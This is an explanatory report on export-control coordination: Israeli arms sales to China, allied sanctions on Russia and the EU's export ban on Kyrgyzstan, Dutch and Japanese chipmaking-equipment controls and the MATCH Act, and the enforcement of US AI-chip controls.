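Governments have responded by agreeing in smaller groups on which items to control, then adding them to their national lists. In September 2024 the United States imposed controls on quantum computers and some chip technology in this way, and waived the licence requirement for exports to countries with matching controls. The European Union added similar items to its own list in 2025. The allied controls on chipmaking equipment follow the same approach. Russia cannot veto these controls, but countries outside the group have not committed to adopting them, and exporters must deal with national lists that no longer quite match.

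### How Washington stopped Israeli arms sales to China

States have also enforced controls on one another outside the regimes. Israel belongs to none of the four regimes, though it largely follows their lists. In the 1990s, Israel Aircraft Industries agreed to install its Phalcon radar on a Russian-built aircraft for China. The radar would have let Chinese commanders track aircraft hundreds of kilometres away, including American ones in a war over Taiwan. The first plane was worth about $250 million, and China was expected to order more.

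Israel maintained that the radar contained no American technology, which would have left Washington with no claim to control its re-export. Washington relied instead on Israel's need for American support. Some members of Congress wanted to withhold $250 million of aid, and President Clinton raised the sale with Prime Minister Ehud Barak. Barak cancelled the sale in July 2000, while he depended on American help in peace talks with the Palestinians. Israel later paid China about $350 million in compensation.

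In the 1990s Israel sold China Harpy drones, which seek out and destroy radars, reportedly for about $55 million. In 2004 China sent some back to Israel for what Israel described as maintenance. American officials believed it was an upgrade and demanded that Israel keep the drones. The Pentagon suspended cooperation on several projects, including Israel's part in developing the F-35 fighter.

In August 2005 the United States and Israel reached an understanding on Israeli arms exports. The same department of Israel's defence ministry had both promoted and controlled arms sales, so in 2006 the ministry created a separate agency for export control. In 2007 Israel's parliament passed a defence export law that required licences for marketing as well as for export, which let officials object before a company had signed a contract.

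The sanction suited its purpose because, unlike the Battle Act's all-or-nothing cutoff, it let the Pentagon suspend one project at a time and restore it when Israel cooperated, and because a place in the F-35 programme was worth far more to Israel than servicing a few drones. However, Israel depended on the United States for weapons and diplomatic support more than most allies do, so the same pressure might not have worked on Germany or Japan.

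The first dispute did not prevent the second. The Israeli government may have thought that servicing old drones was different from selling a new radar, just as European governments in the 1950s treated old contracts differently from new ones. The licensing reform gave the government a regular way to settle such questions before they reached Washington. China later built its own radar aircraft.

### A coalition against Russia

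After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain and other governments restricted technology exports there at the same time. The coalition eventually included nearly forty governments. The United States also extended its foreign direct product rule to Russia, but exempted countries that adopted similar controls.

Ukrainian and Western investigators took apart Russian missiles and drones to identify their parts. The EU, the United States, Britain and Japan used these findings to draw up a list of common high-priority items. The list has 50 customs codes, including codes for chips, radio equipment and machine tools. It is easier to enforce than CoCom's lists were, because a customs officer can look up a code without judging a technical specification.

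Since March 2024, EU exporters of certain sensitive goods have had to forbid re-export to Russia in their sales contracts. When a Dutch firm sells listed electronics to a Turkish distributor, for example, the contract must include this ban and give the Dutch firm an adequate remedy if the distributor violates it. Sales to close partners such as the United States and Japan are exempt. In April 2026 the EU required a similar clause for tanker sales, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026).

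This clause has much the same weakness as CoCom's import certificate. It binds only the first buyer, who can sell to a local firm that has no contract with the Dutch exporter. Proving a breach would require tracing the goods through both sales, which the exporter has little commercial reason to do.

Governments can also enforce export controls through banks. In December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. A bank cut off from the dollar would lose far more than it could earn in fees from Russian business. Turkish exports to Russia in January 2024 were more than a third lower than a year earlier, as banks delayed or refused payments. But banks often cannot tell whether a payment is for microchips or washing machines, so some of the lost trade was lawful.

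The EU can forbid its own firms to deal with a foreign bank. In April 2026 it imposed this ban on four banks in Kyrgyzstan, Laos and Azerbaijan, and lifted it from five other financial institutions after they promised to stop the activities that had led to their listing. The Commission's *Questions and Answers on the 20th package of sanctions against Russia* adds that talks had made several other proposed listings unnecessary. These promises are good evidence that the institutions wanted access to European business, but weaker evidence that fewer payments reached Russia's suppliers, because traders can change banks or use payment agents. Some agents offset debts against one another so that no money has to cross the Russian border.

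### The EU as a coalition of its own

The EU's member states adopt sanctions together but enforce them through 27 national customs systems. The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) examined this enforcement from February 2022 to the end of 2025, with visits to five member states. It found that companies could engage in "forum-shopping" by sending goods through countries with weaker checks. The Brussels Times' *Too late, too narrow* (2026), an article on the audit, reports that Baltic customs authorities demanded more documents than those in Italy and Bulgaria.

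The auditors also found that the Commission had passed on only 10 percent of 2,600 whistleblower reports for further action. National authorities did not have to tell the Commission what they did with the reports they received. The EU's sanctions envoy, who visits transit countries, could not offer them money for cooperating, while American officials in the 1980s could offer easier licences.

Companies can avoid EU controls by having a subsidiary outside the EU make the goods. Research from the Kyiv School of Economics, cited by the auditors, found that subsidiaries of Western companies had made 44 percent of the goods exported to Russia from countries without sanctions. Since 2024 the EU has required parent companies to use their best efforts to keep foreign subsidiaries from undermining the sanctions. It has not claimed direct authority over those subsidiaries. Such a claim would be hard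 to reconcile with its objections in 1982 to American claims over European subsidiaries.

In CoCom a single veto could prolong a control, whereas EU sanctions lapse unless the member states renew them unanimously, usually every six or twelve months. One government can threaten to end controls that all the others want to keep. New measures also need unanimity. When the EU adopted its 20th sanctions package in April 2026, its foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said the EU had "finally broken the deadlock".

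### The export ban on Kyrgyzstan

In June 2023 the EU gave itself the power to ban exports of specified goods to a country that traders use to get around EU sanctions on Russia. The country must present a "continuing and particularly high risk" of circumvention, according to the legal test quoted by the campaign group Freedom for Eurasia. The EU did not use the power for almost three years.

Kyrgyzstan belongs to the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union that includes Russia. Goods that clear customs there can move on through regional trade channels with little further control. In February 2026 the EU's envoy, David O'Sullivan, visited the capital, Bishkek. Bland (2026) reports in *EU Sanctions Seminar in Bishkek Puts Kyrgyzstan's Russia Trade Under Scrutiny* that the EU was watching about 80 categories of goods. It had found around 50 of them in Russian weapons and considered the other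 30 important for making such weapons.

On 23 April 2026 the EU banned exports to Kyrgyzstan under two customs codes. Interfax's *EU activates anti-circumvention tool for first time* (2026) lists them as 8457 10, for metalworking machining centres, and 8517 62, for equipment that transmits voice, images or data. The second code covers network switches and routers as well as radios, so the ban also affects Kyrgyz businesses that want an office network.

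The EU said Kyrgyzstan had systematically and persistently failed to stop re-exports of these goods, but it denied that the ban was a sanction against the country and continued to offer technical assistance. Legally, the EU was restricting its own exporters, so it did not need to claim authority over any Kyrgyz firm. The Kyrgyz foreign ministry objected that the EU had acted despite continuing negotiations and regular visits, according to Fergana's *Kyrgyzstan accused the EU of double standards* (2026).

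The EU's response combined help with punishment. Seven weeks after the ban, it held a full-day seminar in Bishkek to teach companies, banks and freight firms how to comply. Training can help an honest importer recognise a suspicious order, but it does less to stop a trader whose business is re-exporting to Russia.

RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine exposes how Russia still gets around EU sanctions* (2026) reports that, according to Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, 50 firms linked to risky trade stopped operating in Kyrgyzstan after the ban. He took this as proof that the tool worked and asked the EU to use it more widely. The closures suggest that the ban had some effect, but a trader can register a new company quickly, and the number of firms does not show how many machines they had moved.

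In July 2026 the EU's 21st package added two Kazakh companies, three more Kyrgyz companies and another Kyrgyz bank to its restrictions (Ismailov, *EU Sanctions Kazakhstan Kyrgyzstan Firms in Latest Russia Package*, 2026). In October the EU sanctioned nine more entities, including two trading firms in Turkey and a Russian payment agent that had helped to import banned European goods (The Brussels Times, *EU cracks down on oil sanctions evasion*, 2026). The EU also adopted its largest set of listings ever, almost 1,600 aimed at Russia's military industry and its supply chains (EEAS, *EU adopts its largest-ever package of sanctions listings*, 2026). By late November the Commission was proposing restrictions on Kyrgyzstan's cryptocurrency firms.

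### Deterrence or a different route?

Trade between the EU and Russia fell 77 percent, from €253 billion in 2021 to €58 billion in 2025. These totals include both imports and exports, and much of the fall came from Europe buying less Russian oil and gas, so the totals are weak evidence of whether Russian factories could still obtain European machine tools. The auditors' more relevant finding was that sanctions had largely stopped direct exports of the goods Russia's military needed most.

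Indirect trade grew at the same time. EU exports of common high-priority items to Kyrgyzstan were nearly 800 percent higher in the first ten months of 2025 than before the invasion, according to Freedom for Eurasia. The auditors found that EU exports of selected priority goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Turkey rose along with those countries' exports to Russia and Belarus. Re-exports would produce this pattern, although local demand and purchases from other suppliers could explain part of it.

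The size of the leak depends on how much firms sold before. Suppose EU firms used to sell 10 machines a year to Kyrgyzstan and now sell 90, an increase of 800 percent. The extra 80 could replace at most 8 percent of the lost direct sales to Russia if those had been 1,000 a year, but as much as 80 percent if they had been 100.

If the EU then banned these exports and sales to Kyrgyzstan fell to zero, the 80 machines might go through Kazakhstan instead, Russian factories might buy 80 Chinese machines, or the factories might go without. Kyrgyz trade figures would look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, officials would have to track EU exports to every plausible transit country and Russia's imports from every supplier. They could still miss goods that traders had misdescribed, or goods that had never reached the country named on the export papers, which CoCom's delivery verifications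 were meant to catch.

The auditors could not estimate how much more trade the sanctions would have stopped if every member state had fully enforced them. The Commission's analysis shows that some goods still get through, since investigators keep finding EU parts in recently made Russian missiles and drones. But the auditors also found that Russia was paying more for dual-use goods from countries outside the EU. Traders charge more for taking risks or using longer routes, so the higher prices suggest that the controls cost Russia money even when the goods arrive. The prices do not show how many orders Russian buyers gave up.

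## How are allies brought into line on chipmaking equipment?

Since 2022 the United States has tightened its own controls on chipmaking equipment first and then bargained with the Netherlands and Japan for matching controls. Both have adopted many of them, but each round took months, and Chinese chipmakers bought heavily in the meantime. By December 2026 Congress was close to passing the MATCH Act, which would give allies a deadline to match U.S. controls and require the Commerce Department to control their exports itself if they missed it.

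### Who makes the tools

A chipmaker builds a chip in layers. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film on a silicon wafer, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the unwanted material and measure the result. The American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply much of the equipment for depositing, etching and measuring, and Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with them. The Dutch firm ASML dominates lithography, the printing step.

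ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. It has never shipped one to China, so the bargaining has mostly been over its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which shine light of a longer wavelength through water. Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips with these machines by exposing the same layer several times, though more slowly and with more defects.

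### From the American rules to the Dutch and Japanese lists

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted exports of equipment to Chinese factories that made advanced chips, and required American citizens and companies to get a licence before helping those factories in any way. An American official told reporters that such controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us", according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Netherlands and Japan reportedly agreed with the United States in January 2023 to adopt similar controls, but the three governments never published the terms.

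| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 July 2023 | Japan begins to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. |
| 1 September 2023 | The Netherlands begins to require licences for ASML's newer immersion machines and some other tools. |
| 1 January 2024 | The Dutch government partly withdraws a licence to ship two of these models to China. |
| 7 September 2024 | Dutch licensing extends to two older immersion models. |
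| 1 April 2025 | The Netherlands adds more measuring and inspection equipment. |

Neither government named China as the target. Japan required licences for all destinations but made them easier to get for 42 friendly ones.

In September 2024 the Netherlands began requiring its own export licence for the two older ASML models, which settled the question of which government had jurisdiction. The United States had claimed control over these machines since October 2023 through its zero de minimis limit. ASML now applied to the Dutch government instead of the US government. Exports of the machines remained controlled, as the United States wanted, but the Dutch government decided which ones to license.

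### What China bought while governments talked

The Japanese controls took effect 289 days after the American ones, and the Dutch controls 329 days after. Even then, ASML had licences to keep shipping the newer immersion machines until the end of 2023. Its annual reports show how much it sold to China over this period.

| Year | ASML sales to China | Share of total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2.9 billion | 14% |
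| 2023 | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €10.2 billion | 36% |

China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, just after the Dutch published their rules. Other suppliers also sold more to China. The House select committee on China reported in 2025 that Chinese buyers spent $38 billion on tools from the main foreign suppliers in 2024, or 39 percent of those companies' revenue.

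These figures probably overstate the stockpiling. ASML said it was able to fill Chinese orders from earlier years because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs. Many of the machines were also for factories making older kinds of chips, which the controls did not aim to stop. But a buyer who expects a ban has good reason to order early, and nearly a year's notice made this easy.

An export ban comes too late for machines already in Chinese factories, but those machines still need maintenance, so the allies have increasingly argued about servicing. In 2025 American officials asked Japan and the Netherlands to stop Tokyo Electron and ASML staff from maintaining the companies' machines at Chinese plants, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*.

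### Could the allies match American controls under their own laws?

The United States can restrict exports of listed products, exports to named buyers, exports for certain uses, and help from Americans even when no product crosses a border. Most allies have much narrower powers. The table draws mainly on CSIS, which compared their laws in early 2025.

| | Can it control equipment that no multilateral regime lists? | Can it restrict named Chinese chip firms? |
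|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes, and did so in 2023 | Only through sanctions |
| Germany | Yes, under the same EU regulation | Only through sanctions |
| Japan | Yes, and did so in 2023 | Only over weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes, but with narrower powers than the United States |
| Taiwan | Yes, including some controls specific to China | Yes; it listed Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC in June 2025 |

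The Dutch restricted exports of chipmaking equipment under Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security. Japan used a 1949 foreign trade law. Neither had to wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement to add the equipment to its control list, which can take up to three years.

Servicing is harder to control. Suppose an ASML engineer based in Shanghai goes to a nearby factory to recalibrate a machine delivered in 2021. The Dutch government can require a licence for any listed part or software the engineer brings from the Netherlands, but there may be nothing to license if the engineer brings only a laptop and their own expertise. American law covers this work when an American does it, but most allies have no equivalent rule. EU law covers technical assistance connected with weapons of mass destruction and some military uses,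 but it would be hard to show that a commercial chip factory falls under either.

CSIS concludes that a lack of legal powers only partly explains why allied controls are looser, and that willingness and enforcement capacity matter too. The history of these controls supports this. The Netherlands and Japan found the legal means to control equipment within a year of deciding to do so. Allied parliaments could also pass a law on servicing, just as Japan's passed one on penalties within months of the Toshiba scandal. A lack of powers can explain why an ally can't act immediately, but not why it has failed to act in four years.

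### Permission for allied factories in China

The 2022 American rules also affected allied chipmakers that owned factories in China. Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes them in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC makes processors in Nanjing. All of them use American tools. If Washington had applied the rules fully, it would have hurt companies from South Korea and Taiwan, whose cooperation it wanted.

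BIS first gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC one-year permits. It then made them "validated end users", a status with no expiry date that let them receive approved American equipment without a licence for each shipment. Samsung and SK Hynix got this status in October 2023, and TSMC got it later. This conditional licensing was much like the easier terms that neutral countries earned in the 1980s, except that the United States granted it to factories instead of countries.

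In late August and early September 2025 the United States announced that it would end the status for all three companies on 31 December. BIS said it would license what they needed to run their existing factories but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. It expected the change to bring about 1,000 more licence applications a year. Around the end of December it replaced the status with annual licences for 2026.

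The factories could keep running, but the companies now had to seek American approval again every year. Yearly approval gives Washington a regular chance to attach conditions. It also makes factories in China harder to plan, because chipmakers order equipment many months ahead. South Korea and Taiwan have particular reason to worry, because the American equipment rules of December 2024 exempted Japan and the Netherlands but not them.

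### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of the House introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or MATCH Act, on 2 April 2026. Senators from both parties introduced their own version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 13 April. The House bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered a milder text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), before the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April.

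| | House, as introduced | Senate, as introduced | House, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| One possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licences to sell covered tools | Refuse | Refuse | Presume refusal |
| Licences to service tools in covered factories | Refuse | Refuse | Required, but with no policy of refusal |

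Under the rewritten House bill, American agencies would have 90 days to identify "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning tools and components that China and other countries of concern do not make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The agencies would also identify the factories the controls cover. Meanwhile, diplomats would ask each allied supplier country to adopt matching controls. After 120 days, the diplomats would have to tell Congress how the talks were going and what further incentives might help.

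By day 240 the agencies would either certify that all allied supplier countries had complied or give Congress a list of those that had not. The Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on equipment from the listed countries. It could claim jurisdiction directly, through the foreign direct product rule or similar means, or restrict the American components that the equipment needs. It would also write to the heads of the companies concerned to explain the penalties.

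Washington could lift these controls if an ally later complied, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its own controls, including by granting licences too freely. CoCom had no such remedy for lax enforcement.

All three versions spare existing factories in China from the countrywide controls as long as a company from outside China still owns and runs them. The Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC plants would qualify, but they would still need their annual American licences.

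The first House version of the bill went much further than the rewritten one. It covered every DUV immersion machine and several kinds of etching and deposition tools, whatever their performance. It named 15 Chinese firms as deserving comprehensive controls, and it could cover a factory because its owner had a joint research agreement with a Chinese toolmaker. Both American and foreign manufacturers objected. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) quotes an expert who called it a "runaway train". The rewritten bill dropped the countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make, but kept the one on ASML's immersion machines.

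### How the threat is meant to work

Without the act, the Dutch government can choose whether ASML sells in China. If the threat in the act is credible, ASML loses the sales either way, and the Dutch government can choose only whether it or the American government blocks them. Matching the American controls would then cost the Netherlands little extra and would let the Dutch government keep making the licensing decisions.

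The Battle Act of 1951 made a similar threat, but presidents could waive it case by case for as long as they liked. The MATCH Act allows one short extension, and only for allies that are taking "concrete, verifiable steps". Its penalty also falls on the chipmaking equipment trade itself, so Washington could impose it without weakening the alliance's defences, whereas cutting off Denmark's military aid under the Battle Act would have weakened them.

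Officials would still have some discretion. An ally could satisfy the act with policies that have "the same practical effect" as the American controls, and the agencies would judge whether its policies met that standard. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, predicts that the administration will enforce no more than the minimum. To avoid a quarrel, an administration could accept a fairly weak Dutch rule as equivalent.

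The deadline could also start another rush to buy. The rewritten House bill could give allies up to 300 days, less than the 329 that the Dutch took in 2022 and 2023. At its 2024 rate, ASML would sell about €8.4 billion of equipment to China in 300 days, although the act would cover only part of that equipment. The agencies would have to explain how they have prevented stockpiling only if they want the extension.

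### The case for controlling servicing

The bill's supporters argue that current rules are both unfair and easy to evade. In a statement published by Senate Democrats, the Republican senator Pete Ricketts said that China uses front companies to get around controls on particular firms, and that stricter rules at home than abroad disadvantage American companies. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued on security grounds that "[w]ithout these tools, China can't make their own chips", in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

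American toolmakers are not allowed to service machines in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are. ChinaTalk reports that servicing in China can bring in as much as 25 percent of a company's income. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at the factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. Some experts think all the machines would stop working within a year without this help.

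ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese factories would stop so quickly. Most of the field engineers are Chinese and were hired in China, and a factory could employ them directly if the foreign companies left. Parts would be a bigger problem. The laser in a DUV machine wears out, for example, and the usual replacement comes from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. A Beijing company might supply a substitute, and unauthorised dealers already sell many other parts. A ban on visits by engineers would therefore achieve much less than a ban that also covered lasers and other hard-to-copy parts.

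### How allies responded

On 18 November, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Dutch foreign ministry had called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The Dutch had themselves restricted some sales to China, but they objected to Congress deciding which ones to stop. In early December the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, likewise said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation.

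The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned to spend 9 and 10 December in Washington trying to stop the bill, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He and Prime Minister Jetten had promised to do everything they could to get it scrapped. The bill also affects the Japanese companies Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon.

China's share of ASML's sales had fallen to about a fifth by then, but the possible loss was still large. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put it at up to $9 billion in sales. A Taiwanese news report, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), cites a JPMorgan estimate that the controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. If China's share stayed the same, that would be about half of ASML's Chinese business. Losing half seems more plausible than losing all of it, since ASML also sells China equipment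 for ordinary chips.

When the EU complained, the White House reportedly replied that Congress was acting on its own. That may be true, but it also helps an administration to be able to tell allies that it would prefer a friendly agreement while pointing to a law that forces it to act without one. ChinaTalk expects a similar benefit in talks with Beijing.

The Netherlands had also moved closer to Washington in June by joining Pax Silica. The United States launched this pact in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Britain and others to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other goods needed for AI. Members say they will protect sensitive technology, but the pact is not binding and has no common control list or joint review of licences. It can offer the Dutch investment and a part in its discussions, but the dispute in November showed that it has not settled who licenses ASML's exports.

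In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the act was expected to join the Senate's annual defence bill. In early December, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said that the act was too broad and might slip to 2027. But a Senate hearing about smuggled Nvidia chips had increased support for tougher controls, and by 9 December the act was in the House's final version of the defence bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days. Press reports in November and December still gave the allies' deadline as 150 days, as in the Senate text.

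### Is coordination harder than it was under CoCom?

Lind and Mastanduno argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that CoCom struggled even though it worked under better conditions than exist today. They judge that China is a more diffuse threat to America's allies than the Soviet Union was, and much more important to their trade. The allies also lack a standing committee like CoCom in which to agree on controls against China.

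In the early 1950s, the allies could refuse to sell strategic goods to the Soviet bloc without losing a major market. China, by contrast, provided more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024. China can also retaliate, and its ambassador to the Netherlands warned that it "won't just swallow" Dutch cooperation with the American controls.

It is harder to tell how much the allies' views of the threat matter. Japan is much closer to China than the Netherlands is and could easily become involved in a war over Taiwan. If fear of China determined their policies, Japan should have gone well beyond the Dutch. It did act nearly six weeks earlier, but it has also let its companies keep servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories. Japan has a lot of trade with China to lose, which may offset its greater fear.

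CoCom members changed their control lists together. Without such a forum, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands began their controls on different dates, and China could buy from whichever country had not yet acted. But a new CoCom would also give allies a say over American exports. Reuters noted that the Trump administration had loosened controls on advanced chips while Congress was asking allies to tighten theirs on the machines that make them. In CoCom, the Dutch could have objected to those chip sales or vetoed them. Washington may prefer to set a deadline for its allies partly because that doesn't restrict its own exports.

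The main reply to Lind and Mastanduno is that today's controls need fewer countries to cooperate. CoCom needed seventeen members, and some neutral countries, to withhold a huge range of goods. An agreement among the United States, the Netherlands and Japan covers most of the supply of the most important chipmaking tools. The Netherlands and Japan both adopted controls within a year of the American rules, which is a better record than one would expect from the argument about conditions alone.

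In a small group, one member that holds out can defeat the control. The cost of cooperating also falls on a few well-known companies with easy access to their governments. Whether a ban is worth that cost depends on the tool. Chinese toolmakers are at or near the level needed to etch and deposit layers for advanced chips, so a ban on Tokyo Electron's tools might soon move the orders to Chinese competitors. But losing ASML's lithography machines could end advanced chipmaking in China for some years, according to ChinaTalk.

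The allies therefore have the most to gain from joint controls on lithography machines and their parts, and the least from controls on tools that China can nearly make itself. Lind and Mastanduno think allied agreement will last only if Washington stays selective, and they expect politicians to find that difficult. The first House bill illustrates their concern. Manufacturers, including American ones, lobbied against it and got it narrowed within three weeks, but they were protecting their sales and would have had the same reason to oppose a justified ban.

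## How are controls on AI chips enforced in partner countries?

ASML can track its lithography machines because it sells only a few hundred a year and its engineers visit them regularly. AI chips are much harder to track. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the advanced ones, sells millions a year, many through server makers and distributors. A chip fits in a suitcase, is easy to resell and works without visits from its maker.

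American officials therefore depend on the countries where traders resell chips and where companies install them. Singapore is a trading centre, Taiwanese firms assemble many of the servers that hold the chips, and Malaysia has a fast-growing data-centre industry. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building very large data centres. None of these five governments belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so the United States has had to negotiate with each separately.

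### Which sales need a licence?

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest controls generally start at a TPP of 4,800.

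American regulations formally require a licence to send such chips anywhere in the world, but BIS does not enforce most of that requirement. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, July 2026), a BIS rule, sets out where it does. Exporters need a licence for countries that BIS groups together over national security, missile technology or an arms embargo, except for some trusted partners. Saudi Arabia is in the missile technology group. Elsewhere, exporters need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

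Under these rules, a Malaysian-owned company could order 1,000 chips for a data centre in Johor without a licence, but a Chinese-owned company would need one for the same order. A trader buying for a Chinese customer therefore has a strong incentive to set up a company that appears Malaysian-owned.

### Who checks after delivery?

The exporter is supposed to notice a suspicious buyer before the sale. In May 2025 BIS issued a list of warning signs and recommended checks, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. After delivery, an American export control officer may make an end-use check. Analysts in Washington use shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to choose which shipments to check. If the buyer refuses access or the officer cannot find the goods, BIS should put the buyer on a watch list or open an investigation.

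BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. The checks covered all kinds of dual-use goods, so only some concerned AI chips. Officers posted at embassies and consulates made about 88 percent of the checks. There were 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), so each made about 135 checks on average.

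In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, asked Congress for a much larger enforcement staff. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026) gives the figures.

| | 2026 fiscal year | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

More officers will help only if BIS acts on what they find. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined checks in China and Hong Kong. In the 2024 fiscal year, BIS selected about one in 10,000 exports for a check after shipment (174 of about 1.8 million). That ratio overstates the problem because most of those exports were probably ordinary goods that needed no licence.

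The auditors' findings about the checks BIS did select are more worrying. Of 642 selected over five years, 99 were still open in its computer system. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, and managers did not know until the auditors told them. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. Because of the delays, BIS had not added the Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory checks to its watch list. The system could not send reminders, so supervisors had to look up each case by hand.

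BIS has also had trouble with licensing. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports turnover of nearly 20 percent among its rulemaking and licensing staff. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the average licence took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. BIS instead compares the 2025 figure with 60 days in 2024. Warren also wrote in July that BIS had added no companies to the Entity List since October 2025. This matters because smugglers can keep forming new companies.

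In the 1950s, American officials complained that allied agencies had too few staff to enforce the controls. The United States now has too few staff of its own to enforce the controls on AI chips.

### The tiers and caps of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which offered countries and companies more chips in return for safeguards. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the aim was to set security standards abroad and make sure the world's AI "runs on American rails".

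| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Few restrictions |
| 2 | All others, including Singapore, Malaysia, the UAE and Saudi Arabia | Limited by caps |
| 3 | China, Russia, other countries under an arms embargo, and Macau | Banned |

Each tier 2 country could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. That equals 50,000 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. A government could double its country's cap by making certain commitments to Washington. Small orders did not count towards the cap. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* puts the limit for a small order at 1,700 H100s.

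A company could also avoid the country's cap by getting approved status for its data centres. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed, a company with headquarters outside tier 1 could install up to 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in each country where it had approval in early 2025, rising to just over 5 billion (about 320,000 H100s) by 2027. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes a broader approval for companies from tier 1 countries, which let them place up to 7 percent of their worldwide AI computing power in a tier 2 country.

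A Malaysian company without approved status could never have bought 60,000 H100s under the ordinary cap, even if nobody else in the country bought any. With approved status, it could have bought them within a year or so without using up other buyers' share. The rule therefore gave large buyers a strong commercial reason to accept American safeguards.

BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists what an approved data centre had to satisfy. The conditions covered:

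- who owned the company;
- cybersecurity, including FedRAMP High, the American government's strict standard for cloud services;
- the staff and the supply chain;
- additional protection designed for AI.

The owner of the chips had to apply. If another company owned or guarded the building, the applicant had to name that company, and BIS could demand written assurances from it. These conditions resembled the 1991 safeguards on supercomputers but applied to sites with tens of thousands of chips.

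CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes tier 2 countries as having some access to AI chips, but less than the top tier. The ranking put some NATO members, such as Poland, below others. CSIS notes that cloud companies choose sites for cheap power and low barriers to building, so many of their preferred locations are in countries that are not reliably aligned with Washington. The caps would have slowed building there, but they would also have encouraged those countries to look for other suppliers.

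### The rule's withdrawal

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule, so the rule provides no evidence on whether the caps would have worked. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* noted that BIS promised a replacement. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change* describes a 2026 draft with a simpler procedure for orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's newer chips. By late July BIS had not issued a final version.

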